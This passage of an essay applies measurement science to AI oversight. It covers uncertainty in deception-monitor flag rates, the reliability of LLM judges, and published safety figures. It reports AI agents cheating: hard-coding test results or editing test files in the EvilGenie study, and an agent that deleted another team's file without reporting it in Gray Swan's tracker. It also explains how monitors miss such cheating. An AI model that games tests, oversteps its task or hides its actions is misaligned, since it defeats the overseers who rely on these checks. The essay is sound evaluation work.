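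Agreement between different types of instrument is a further step. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. Others found it hard to reproduce the clay, and nobody had good reason to think it shrank in proportion to temperature. But according to Chang's book, as quoted in NYU's notes, the rival methods were just as poorly founded, and "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

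Chang's general answer is *epistemic iteration*. As a summary from The HPS Podcast puts it, inquiry starts from an imperfect position, and people use what they find to correct that position. People first trusted temperature instruments because their rise and fall roughly matched what felt hot or cold, and later used the instruments to correct those feelings. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has just been in ice water and cool to one that has just been in a hot bath, but a thermometer shows the same temperature in both cases.

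OpenAI's staff did something similar when they sided with their factual grader against some of the human assessments. That can be legitimate, as it was to trust thermometers over touch. But the thermometers that corrected one another relied on different materials and physical processes, so they were unlikely to share an error. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train one on another's output, so the models may share errors.

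Suppose two judges are each wrong about 10% of transcripts. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the transcripts and are both wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of their shared verdicts are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every transcript, and 10% of their shared verdicts are wrong. Using one judge's labels to train the other could move a pair from the first case towards the second, and a developer who watched only the agreement rate would see it rise and think the judges had improved.

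Refinement can therefore carry over to models that check models, provided that something outside them can show that both are wrong. Logs, planted cases and people who read the transcripts themselves can all do this. The outside check need only cover a sample, so the shop's manager doesn't have to read everything. But the sample has to include cases where the models agree, because errors from a shared blind spot will be among them.

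### When several laboratories run the same test

Metrologists also test their chains through *interlaboratory comparison*. An organiser sends the same object, or objects as alike as possible, to several laboratories. Each reports a value and an uncertainty without seeing the others' results. If two laboratories report a and b, with uncertainties U_a and U_b that should cover about 95% of cases, they can calculate

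E = |a − b| / √(U_a² + U_b²)

A value above 1 suggests that at least one laboratory has overlooked a source of error, or that they measured different things.

The government institutes that test AI systems tried something similar in October and November 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how teams from the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, Singapore at first got 89.9% and the US 96.4%. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to how they extracted answers from the text and how long they let the model write. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%. The UK and US results, 94.8 ± 0.6% and 96.4 ± 0.5%, give an E of about 2 if the margins are 95% ranges, or about 1 if they are standard errors.

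The gap was larger on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The UK reported 73.3 ± 0.4, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7 ± 0.3. For the UK and US, E is about 19, or 9 if the margins are standard errors. The teams had deliberately prompted the model differently on this test. The US team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. The margins may correctly describe how much each score would vary under its own prompt, but "the model's score on SQuAD 2.0" doesn't fully define the quantity being measured unless the prompt is specified.

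In the network's later exercises, the teams usually divided the work instead of repeating it. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and each institute annotated the results in its own language. This works well for studying judges and annotators, but it can't show whether another laboratory would get the same outputs. Seah and colleagues mostly divided the work the same way in their tests on fraud and data leakage, though Australia, Japan and Korea also checked Singapore's English annotations. Each combination of model and language had only a single run of 156 tasks, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

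Korea and Singapore came closer to a real comparison in the exercise on data leakage. Each used its own system to run three AI agents ten times through the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios. The table gives the share of runs that met every safety condition.

| Agent | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57% | 35% |
| Model B | 36% | 14% |
| Model C | 14% | 3% |

Both institutes ranked the agents in the same order, but their results would have given a buyer very different ideas of how safe each agent is. Model A was fully safe 1.6 times as often as Model B in Singapore and about 2.6 times as often in Korea. Singapore AISI attributes the differences to the exercise set-up and to the agents' scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. The rates therefore describe a model together with its scaffolding.

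Some of the agreement was also weaker than it looks. Model C met 64% of the safety conditions in Singapore and 60% in Korea, but the Korean figure came from only 47 conditions, because in 82% of cases the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked anything. The institutes also used the same model as their judge, so a fault in the judge could affect both sets of results. At each institute, people rechecked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the judge on 18% of safety scores, compared with 6% or 7% of correctness scores. In some cases the judge had treated looking at sensitive data as a leak, even though the agent hadn't sent the data anywhere.

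### Who could keep the references

National metrology institutes are obvious candidates to maintain the reference, since they already keep standards for others to use. But a new reference wouldn't by itself make anyone's monitor traceable. NIST, the American institute, states in its policy that other organisations are responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results, so the shop would still have to connect its October chats to whatever NIST offered.

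NIST has started to keep test data for AI. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 NIST announced an AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Private data can stay useful longer than a public benchmark. But this data is for grading models, and a reference for monitors would also need labelled examples of the misbehaviour they are supposed to catch.

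The UK's National Physical Laboratory leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a notice on the procurement site Find Tender, puts the contract at £10.5 million before tax, from April 2026 to March 2030. In *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the laboratory announced an opening event for 10 November and promised work on defining what is being measured and on quantifying uncertainty. Those are sensible places to start, given how much trouble an incomplete definition caused with SQuAD 2.0.

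Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. It doesn't give those authorities the power to certify reference labels or approve a monitor. Standards bodies could write the common procedures, as they did for hardness testing, but someone else would have to run them and keep the transcripts.

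The network of institutes has the most experience of running the same tests in several countries. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the US, and says they will next work on common practices, particularly for agents. The network's first guide recommends validating language-model judges against human judgements on a representative sample. But it mostly covers tests of what models *can* do, and leaves out agents and *propensity* evaluations, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A deception monitor is meant to help with such estimates.

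As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public set of certified transcripts for deception, rule-breaking or harm that two developers could both use to calibrate their monitors. Medical laboratories can look up suitable reference materials and methods in an international database run by the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine. The shop has only its manager, its payment log and a folder of old chats. These are enough for rule 4, but another shop can't use them to compare its own rate with this shop's.

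## Uncertainty: turning a flag rate into a result

In the opening case, a monitor flagged 300 of 10,000 transcripts, or 3%, for deception, but nobody knew its error rates. Suppose the developer runs the monitor on 1,100 transcripts that staff have already labelled. It flags 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 20 of the 1,000 others, so its estimated sensitivity and specificity are 0.80 and 0.98. The developer can use these two numbers to correct the 3% and work out how far off the corrected figure might be.

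Metrologists have an agreed method for the second part. When the BIPM surveyed national laboratories in the late 1970s, almost all wanted a common procedure for expressing uncertainty, but they did not agree on what it should be. The procedure they eventually adopted is in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected edition of the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. According to JCGM's minutes, 747 ISO standards refer to the guide.

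### How metrologists combine uncertainties

A result usually depends on several inputs, each with its own uncertainty. JCGM expresses each uncertainty as a standard deviation, called a *standard uncertainty*, and distinguishes two ways of finding it. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated observations, such as the scatter when a cook weighs the same flour ten times. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate or experience with similar instruments. Suppose the cook knows only, from the scale's leaflet, that readings are never more than 3 g out. Every error between −3 g and +3 g is then equally plausible, and the standard uncertainty is 3/√3, or about 1.7 g.

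JCGM treats Type A and Type B evaluations the same way and notes that Type B can be just as reliable when there are few observations. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%.

The *law of propagation of uncertainty* combines the inputs. If the result y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and their errors are small and independent, then

u²(y) = Σ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² × u²(xᵢ)

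where u is a standard uncertainty and each derivative tells us how far the result moves when one input changes slightly. Take a floor of 14 m by 10 m, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 m on each side. An error in the length gets multiplied by 10 and an error in the width by 14, so they contribute 0.5 and 0.7 square metres. Together they make √(0.5² + 0.7²), or about 0.86 square metres. A table of such contributions is an *uncertainty budget*, and its main use is to show which input deserves more work.

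Metrologists multiply the standard uncertainty by a *coverage factor*, k, to get a range that probably contains the true value. A factor of 2 gives roughly 95% coverage if the errors follow a bell curve. JCGM requires people to state the factor. If the British and American institutes had stated it for their reading-test scores, readers would know whether the margins were 95% ranges or standard errors.

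### Correcting the flag rate

Some flags come from deceptive transcripts that the monitor caught, and the others are false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

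Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and medical researchers have used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, examine it as a correction for language-model judges. For the 300 flags it gives

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 = 1.28%

so about 128 of the 10,000 transcripts were deceptive.

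The denominator is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags deceptive and honest transcripts equally often, in which case no correction can recover the true rate. If the monitor had flagged only 150 transcripts, the numerator would be negative and the formula would give −0.6%. A rate can't be negative, but this result would mean that deception is probably rare, or that the true specificity is higher than 0.98. In that case, it makes sense to report an upper limit.

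### The budget for 300 flags

Applying the law of propagation to the formula, with θ for the true rate, gives

u²(θ) = [u²(flag rate) + (1 − θ)² × u²(specificity) + θ² × u²(sensitivity)] / J²

Each input is a proportion, so its standard uncertainty is √(x(1 − x)/n) for a share x found in n cases. The budget, in percentage points, is:

| Input | Data | Standard uncertainty | Contribution to the result | Share of the variance |
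|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 300 of 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Specificity | 980 of 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 1% |
| Corrected rate | 1.28% | 0.61 | | |

The developer knows the sensitivity much less precisely than the specificity, but this imprecision hardly affects the result, because an error in the sensitivity applies only to the 128 or so deceptive transcripts, while an error in the specificity applies to nearly 9,900 honest ones.

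With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 1.3%, give or take 1.2 points. A developer who reported the raw flag rate would give 3.0%, give or take 0.3 points. The raw figure looks far more precise, but its whole range lies above the corrected range. When the size of a bias is known, JCGM advises against keeping the raw figure and widening its margin, because a correction gives a better estimate.

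The uncertainty budget also shows what to spend money on. Labelling 3,000 more honest transcripts would reduce the standard uncertainty from 0.61 to 0.36 points. Labelling 300 more deceptive ones would reduce it only to 0.60, and running the monitor on 30,000 more transcripts would reduce it only to 0.57. Developers may find this surprising, because they usually try hardest to collect examples of deception.

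All these figures assume the transcripts are independent. If one customer ran the same task 500 times and the monitor flagged 100 of those runs for the same reason, the real uncertainty would be larger.

### What a single flag is worth

Of the 300 flags, about 103 are correct and 197 are false alarms, so a flag is right about a third of the time. That share could be anywhere from about 2% to 66%, because the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.5%.

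The same signal can therefore support a measured rate and still be weak evidence about any one transcript. A developer can estimate the rate by knowing how often the monitor errs, without knowing which transcripts it got wrong. Anyone acting on a particular transcript needs to know whether the monitor got that one right. A flag raises the chance of deception from 1.3% to 34%, which is a strong reason to read the transcript. The flag alone is still a poor reason to add the transcript to a training set as an example of deception, because most transcripts added this way would be honest.

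Category probabilities suit single cases better than bare flags. Bilson and colleagues use them in their framework, developed at the National Physical Laboratory. A flagged transcript would get 0.34 for "deceptive" and 0.66 for "not deceptive", and an unflagged one about 0.003 and 0.997. Later calculations can use these probabilities as inputs. Adding up the probabilities of deception over all 10,000 transcripts again gives about 128.

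Bilson and colleagues trace the uncertainty of a classification to five sources:

1. The training data may contain wrong labels or inaccurate inputs.
2. The input may fit more than one category, as when a lie and an honest mistake produce the same text.
3. Engineers chose one type of model, and another type might have given a different answer.
4. The fitted parameters could have come out differently, for example with more training data.
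5. The new input may itself be inaccurate, such as a transcript with part of its log missing.

One of their case studies classifies land cover from satellite readings, using a fairly simple statistical model that represents four of the five sources explicitly. The other detects an irregular heartbeat from a wearable sensor, using a neural network with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. This method works for large networks but doesn't separate the sources. A developer who prompts someone else's language model is in a worse position, with no access to the training data or the fitting.

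Estimating a rate doesn't require separating them, because a false alarm lowers the measured specificity whatever caused it. This works only if the labelled transcripts resemble the new ones. Bilson and colleagues attach a similar condition to uncertainty methods for classifiers in general.

### Using the same calibration twice

Labelling 1,100 transcripts is expensive, so the developer will want to reuse the results every week. It is easy to miss that the weekly figures will then share any error in those results. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Any error in the standard is present in all ten, so the standard uncertainty of their total resistance in series is 1 ohm. It would be only 0.32 ohms if their errors were independent.

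Suppose the developer averages the corrected rates for ten similar weeks. Treating the rates as independent would give a standard uncertainty of 0.19 points, but it is about 0.57, because every rate was corrected with the same specificity estimate from 1,000 transcripts. Monitoring more weeks doesn't make that estimate more accurate.

An error in the specificity shifts both weeks' corrected rates in the same direction, so it mostly cancels when the weeks are compared. If the monitor flags 400 transcripts in the second week, the corrected rate rises from 1.3% to 2.6%. Each rate is uncertain by about 0.6 points, but the 1.3-point rise has a standard uncertainty of only 0.34 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer can be fairly sure that deception increased without knowing very well how common it was in either week.

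Comparing two AI systems this way is riskier, because the monitor may make different errors on each. Say a second system draws 250 flags. With the first system's calibration, its corrected rate is 0.6%, half that of the first. But perhaps the second system writes more plainly, and the monitor's specificity on its transcripts is 0.99. Its true rate is then

(0.025 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 1.9%

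which makes it the more deceptive of the two. A difference of one point in specificity was enough to reverse the ranking.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem with simulations and real judges. In one simulation, the judge had a J of 0.3 on one model's answers and 0.6 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with a shared calibration gave a larger bias than the raw verdicts, and the corrected 95% intervals contained the true difference less often.

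The real judges graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On maths, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. The models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the judge's raw verdicts gave a difference of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. On biology, its J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the other judge had a similar gap. Fiedler reports a shared-calibration comparison that was confidently negative when the true difference was positive.

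Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its uncertainty. This is good advice, but it means labelling transcripts from every model, which is much of the work a shared calibration was meant to avoid. A high J also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. The monitor in the invented example has a J of 0.78, higher than either judge had on maths or biology, and the ranking still reversed. When deception is this rare, a one-point difference in specificity shifts the flag rate by about as much as the deception rates themselves.

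### Labelling a fresh sample

The developer could instead label a random sample of the very transcripts whose rate is in question. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses the sample to find out how far the monitor's flags are off on average, and subtracts that from the flag rate:

estimate = flag rate − average of (flag − label) in the sample

where a flag and a label of "deceptive" each count as 1. Suppose staff label 1,100 transcripts at random and find 14 deceptive ones, while the monitor flagged 33. The monitor's excess is 19 in 1,100, or 1.7 points, and the estimate is 3.0% − 1.7% = 1.3%. Nobody has to estimate the sensitivity or specificity, and there is no division by J to magnify errors when the monitor is poor.

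A refined version, PPI++, gives the monitor a weight, λ:

estimate = share labelled deceptive + λ × (overall flag rate − flag rate in the sample)

PPI++ is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and does not use the monitor when λ = 0. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when both use the same random labels. They also show that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ matches the most efficient estimator possible. In their simulations, the Rogan-Gladen correction also had more bias and less efficient intervals than the alternatives.

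Their variance formulas give the following for 10,000 monitored transcripts and 1,100 random labels, with the error rates used above.

| Method | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.61 |
| PPI | 0.48 |
| Staff labels alone, ignoring the monitor | 0.34 |
| PPI++ with the best λ (about 0.3) | 0.30 |

These figures are rough because the sample has only 14 deceptive transcripts, but they suggest that the developer would do better to ignore the monitor than to use either of the first two methods. Even the best method gains little from it. The monitor raises more false alarms than there are deceptive transcripts, so its flags add a lot of noise.

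The main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that the labels don't have to be a random sample of this week's transcripts. The developer can collect deceptive examples wherever they turn up, or plant them, and use the same calibration for months. This assumes that the error rates stay the same from one set of transcripts to another, which wasn't true for Fiedler's judges. PPI avoids that assumption but needs new labels for each batch.

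*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for when a judge is worth including. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's labels should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The monitor here has a squared correlation of about 0.26, which fits the small gain in the table.

Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people and then run significance tests on its raw scores. Arawjo found that this produces too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is greatest when agreement is "almost perfect", probably because even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when a judge's scores have little random scatter. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a convincing but false finding, even though the imagined researchers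 had combined several judges, kept a separate validation set and had two people score a random subset.

Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is much too low for rare behaviour. If the true rate of deception were 1.3%, 15 random transcripts would contain none about 82% of the time. The papers also differ on how to calculate confidence intervals. Fiedler uses the bootstrap throughout, which resamples the data many times to see how much the estimate varies, while Arawjo warns against it for samples under 100. In Fiedler's simulations, 95% PPI++ intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, even when the judge was poor.

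### Is uncertainty a number or a doubt?

Metrologists disagree about whether a figure such as 0.6 points is the uncertainty itself or only one way to express it. Under the VIM's definition, taken from the GUM, the uncertainty is the number, which describes a spread of values. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a newer introduction to the GUM documents, defines it instead as the "doubt about the true value of the measurand" that remains after measuring.

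Walter Bich, who convenes the working group responsible for the GUM, argued that the next VIM should use a similar definition. In *Measurement uncertainty*, Bich (2025) objects that the old definition is too easily confused with that of a standard uncertainty, and argues that it needs generalising because many modern measurements involve several quantities at once, Bayesian inference or AI.

Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, oppose the change. They complain that it turns a mathematical entity into a psychological one, and ask whether any metrologist would want to write an uncertainty budget as a list of doubts. They also object to the phrase "the true value", because people generally can't know that value and because the phrase suggests that there is exactly one. Most everyday measurands are too loosely defined to have a single true value. They agree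 that defining uncertainty as a single parameter is too narrow, but would rather broaden the mathematical definition than replace it.

For oversight signals, Bich is right that the old wording is too narrow, since a probability of 0.34 that a transcript is deceptive doesn't describe a spread of values. But the objection about "the true value" seems more important. If informed people disagree about what counts as deception, there may be no single true rate, and a definition that presupposes one makes this easier to forget. The calculation for the 300 flags is the same under either definition.

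### What the interval leaves out

The range of 0.1% to 2.5% covers only the chance variation in three counts. JCGM's much longer list of sources of uncertainty includes an incompletely defined measurand, an unrepresentative sample and inexact reference standards. JCGM warns that omitting an important source can break a traceability chain or lead to wrong decisions. An unrecognised effect can't be included in the uncertainty budget, though it still contributes to the error.

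*Dark uncertainty* is uncertainty that the evaluation misses in this way. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), on measurement in semiconductor manufacturing, describes how it can go unnoticed when the measurand is loosely defined. For example, the width of a line on a chip differs between top and bottom. Similarly, two teams may each report a narrow interval for its deception rate, although only one team counts misleading omissions as deception.

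Mistakes in the reference labels can matter just as much. Suppose 6 of the 20 apparent false alarms in the labelled set were really deceptive transcripts that staff had misread. The specificity would then be 980 out of 994 and the sensitivity 86 out of 106, and the corrected rate would rise from 1.3% to 2.0%. Six wrong labels out of 1,100 would change the result by more than its standard uncertainty. The developer can allow for such mistakes with a Type B evaluation. If any number from none to six seems equally plausible, the estimate rises to about 1.6%, and the uncertainty budget gains an entry of about 0.2 percentage points.

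The calculation also assumes that the monitor's error rates are the same on the 10,000 new transcripts as on the 1,100 labelled ones. If its specificity had fallen from 0.98 to 0.97, false alarms would account for all 300 flags, and there might have been no deception.

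## Classifiers and monitors that read text

To find premature refund messages, the shop could train a classifier on a few thousand labelled chats and then leave it unchanged, or it could put rule 4 in a language model's prompt and ask whether each chat breaks it. Both tools read the same text and return a flag, but they fail in different ways.

A trained classifier normally gives the same chat the same score every time, and the shop can keep a copy of the classifier for years. It can judge chats only by the criteria used to label its training data, so a change to rule 4 requires new labels and retraining.

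A prompted judge needs no labels to start. An employee can reword the question in a minute, and the vendor can replace the underlying model just as quickly, so the judge is harder to keep constant. Its output also includes reasons for the verdict, which help a reviewer find the relevant passage. If the output cites a message at 10:02 and a confirmation at 10:04, staff can look at both. But the reasons may not describe what led to the verdict.

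### Getting the same answer twice

A judge is *reliable* if its answer stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Developers can test this by repeating the question, rewording it, or presenting the material in a different order. Reliability does not guarantee *validity*, which is whether the answer is right. For example, a judge that flagged every chat longer than 300 words would pass all three tests but be useless for rule 4.

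Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested the reliability of 13 language models as judges without human labels. For each of 650 questions, every judge compared all 15 pairs of six answers, in both orders. In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, swapping the order changed Llama 3 8B's verdict in 76% of cases, a small Qwen model's in 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's in 25%.

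The full experiment had an easy version, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard version, with six answers from one model. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard version. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. These models are more than a year old, but the pattern matters for oversight because a developer comparing two versions of one AI system usually faces the hard case.

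People did no better, with inconsistent preferences for 33% of pairs on complex tasks. They sometimes preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so about 6.5 of the 30 verdicts on each question would have had to change to produce any coherent ranking. Fatigue may be part of the reason, since graduate-level researchers spent an average of 10.4 minutes on each hard pair.

Feng and colleagues repeated the whole experiment ten times with two Qwen models, and the overall rate of inconsistency varied by less than 0.3 percentage points. A judge can therefore have a steady average even when many of its individual verdicts depend on the order of the answers. Similarly, a developer who reruns a monitor and gets 3.0% again has learned little about any individual flag.

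Asking the judges to write their own marking criteria first reduced inconsistency between pairs by 16%. Feng and colleagues think that a judge without criteria changes its standard depending on which two answers it is comparing. If so, part of the unreliability comes from not defining what the judges should measure.

The shop can test whether rewording a question changes the judge's verdict by asking it two questions about each of 200 chats, "Does the assistant break rule 4?" and "Does the assistant comply with rule 4?" Two yeses or two noes for the same chat count as an error by the judge, and the shop can find these errors without knowing the right answer.

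More consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, consistency correlated at 0.80 with performance on one benchmark with human-checked answers and at 0.89 on another. Consistency can therefore help in choosing between judges, but it doesn't measure how often the chosen judge is wrong.

### Getting the right answer

Testing a judge's validity requires answers from outside the judge. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy. An agent could write the expected test results into its program or edit the test files. The experiment compared human review with three ways of detecting this cheating: extra tests hidden from the agent, a check for edited test files, and a language-model judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

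It makes sense that the hidden tests helped so little, since a program with hard-coded answers will fail them, but so will a genuine attempt with a bug. The judge could read the code and see which it was. However, the finding covers only "unambiguous" cases, which leaves out those where people are unsure what counts as cheating.

A judge's validity can also change with the material it judges. Fiedler's experiments, which showed how a shared correction can reverse a comparison, included a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. This judge accepted right answers 67 percentage points more often than wrong ones when judging the Qwen model's maths answers, but only 18 points more often when judging Gemma 3 12B's biology answers. The benchmark and the judge were the same in both cases, and repeating the judgements would not have revealed the difference.

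Most developers validate a judge by correlating its scores with a reference, usually human labels. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, object that this tests only one aspect of validity. Following the psychologist Samuel Messick, they argue that an evaluator should also consider the consequences of using the scores. They mention the known biases of safety classifiers against Black and queer online communities. A classifier could agree with its reference labels 97% of the time and still make most of its mistakes by blocking harmless posts from one small group.

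### Why five judges can be little better than one

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take the average or the majority. Feng and colleagues found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average scatters as much as the average of

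n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 2.

Measuring the correlation between two judges' errors requires the correct labels as well as the judges' verdicts. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled transcripts, and two judges each get 100 of them wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 transcripts. If both are wrong on 60, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.56.

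Language models share training text, which could lead them to make the same mistakes, and Fiedler's results weakly suggest that they do. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B come from different companies, but both were worst at judging Gemma 3 12B's biology answers and much better at judging the Qwen model's. Mistral Large's result on Gemma's biology answers was consistent with having no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This doesn't prove that the two judges accepted the same wrong answers, but their agreement on that material would have been poor evidence that they were right.

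Agreement between judges is stronger evidence when they depend on different evidence themselves. If one judge reads the chat and another reads only the payment log, a misleading phrase in the chat can't affect both.

### OpenAI's figures for mental-health emergencies

People now base public claims on these signals. *Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. Readers can apply the five tests to such claims by asking for the measurand, reference, uncertainty and conditions.

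OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

The *measurand* is the share of users whose messages contain possible signs, as OpenAI's detailed guides define them. This differs from the share who are ill, since a user may be writing about a brother or a character in a novel, and a person in crisis may ask only for a recipe. The definition also changes between figures. The 0.15% of users covers explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages covers explicit *or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Combining the two to work out how many such messages a user at risk sends would therefore mix two properties.

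More than 170 clinicians supported the work, and OpenAI reports that they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's responses were desirable. OpenAI gives no agreement rate for judging whether users showed signs of an emergency. The reported rate therefore bears on the 39% to 52% drop in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o. Even for that result, the agreement is modest. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, 71% to 77% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54.

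For *uncertainty*, there is a warning but no range. OpenAI explains that small differences in method can change the figures significantly for such rare events, and that its system has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of cases. It gives no error rates and doesn't say whether it corrected for them. If 0.07% is simply the share flagged, the true share could be quite different:

| Flags that are correct | Cases the system catches | True share of users |
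|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0.016% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.07% |
| 80% | 40% | 0.14% |

These error rates are invented, but none is absurd for an event this rare. Reviewing a few hundred flags would show how many are correct. Finding the missed cases is much harder. Even if the system missed as many users as it found, clinicians would have to read a week of conversations from about 1,400 unflagged users to find one.

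The *conditions* are ChatGPT's traffic around October 2025 and the guides in use then. OpenAI warns that later figures may not be comparable, because the guides and tools will change.

The 0.07% figure is therefore an indication that is useful for planning. Even if it is several times too high, the true number is still tens of thousands of people for every few hundred million users. But the figure couldn't support a claim that emergencies had risen to 0.09% the following year.

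The figures for improvement need similar care, because a headline could use any of three. On an automated test of difficult mental-health conversations, compliant responses rose from 27% to 92%, so non-compliant ones fell by 89%. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant responses fell by 65% in real traffic, and clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses in difficult conversations. These results don't contradict one another, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two figures compare it with an earlier GPT-5.

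### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

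The measurand here is fairly clear. It is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A log is enough to confirm that the file is gone, but deciding whether an action undermines its goal takes more judgment.

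Reporting these rates with decimals overstates their precision. Faisal writes that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, which would make about 125 runs per model if each scenario had one variant. The true count must differ somewhat, because some published rates don't match a whole number of runs out of 125. On that estimate, Astra cheated about once and each Claude model about five times. If two equally honest models cheated six times between them, a split at least as uneven as one to five would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. The data don't show which of these models cheats least, but they clearly show that Grok 4.7 cheats more than any of them.

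Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. With five cheating runs out of 125, chance alone would produce an interval about that wide, so it seems to allow little for grading mistakes. Such mistakes would matter most for the models with the lowest rates. If the grading wrongly marked one honest run in a hundred as cheating, Astra's rate would more than double, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's would hardly change. To rely on the low rates, a buyer needs to know how well the grading agrees with people who read the same runs.

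The average also doesn't show whether cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheats in all five runs of one scenario and never elsewhere gets 4%, and a model that cheats occasionally across many scenarios can get the same rate. The first model's rate depends heavily on whether Gray Swan included that scenario. The company publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check where a model cheated.

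The rates apply to 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote, not to the tasks a customer will assign. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops other laboratories from repeating the test. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves because every model faces the same scenarios. If the grading had published error rates, the larger gaps between models would count as measurements, at least of cheating on this test.

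### Anthropic's monitoring and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). The argument includes claims that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that harm from some other kinds is "likely to be mitigated". These are judgments about the future, which no count of flags could measure directly. Part of the evidence comes from monitoring the company's own use of its models.

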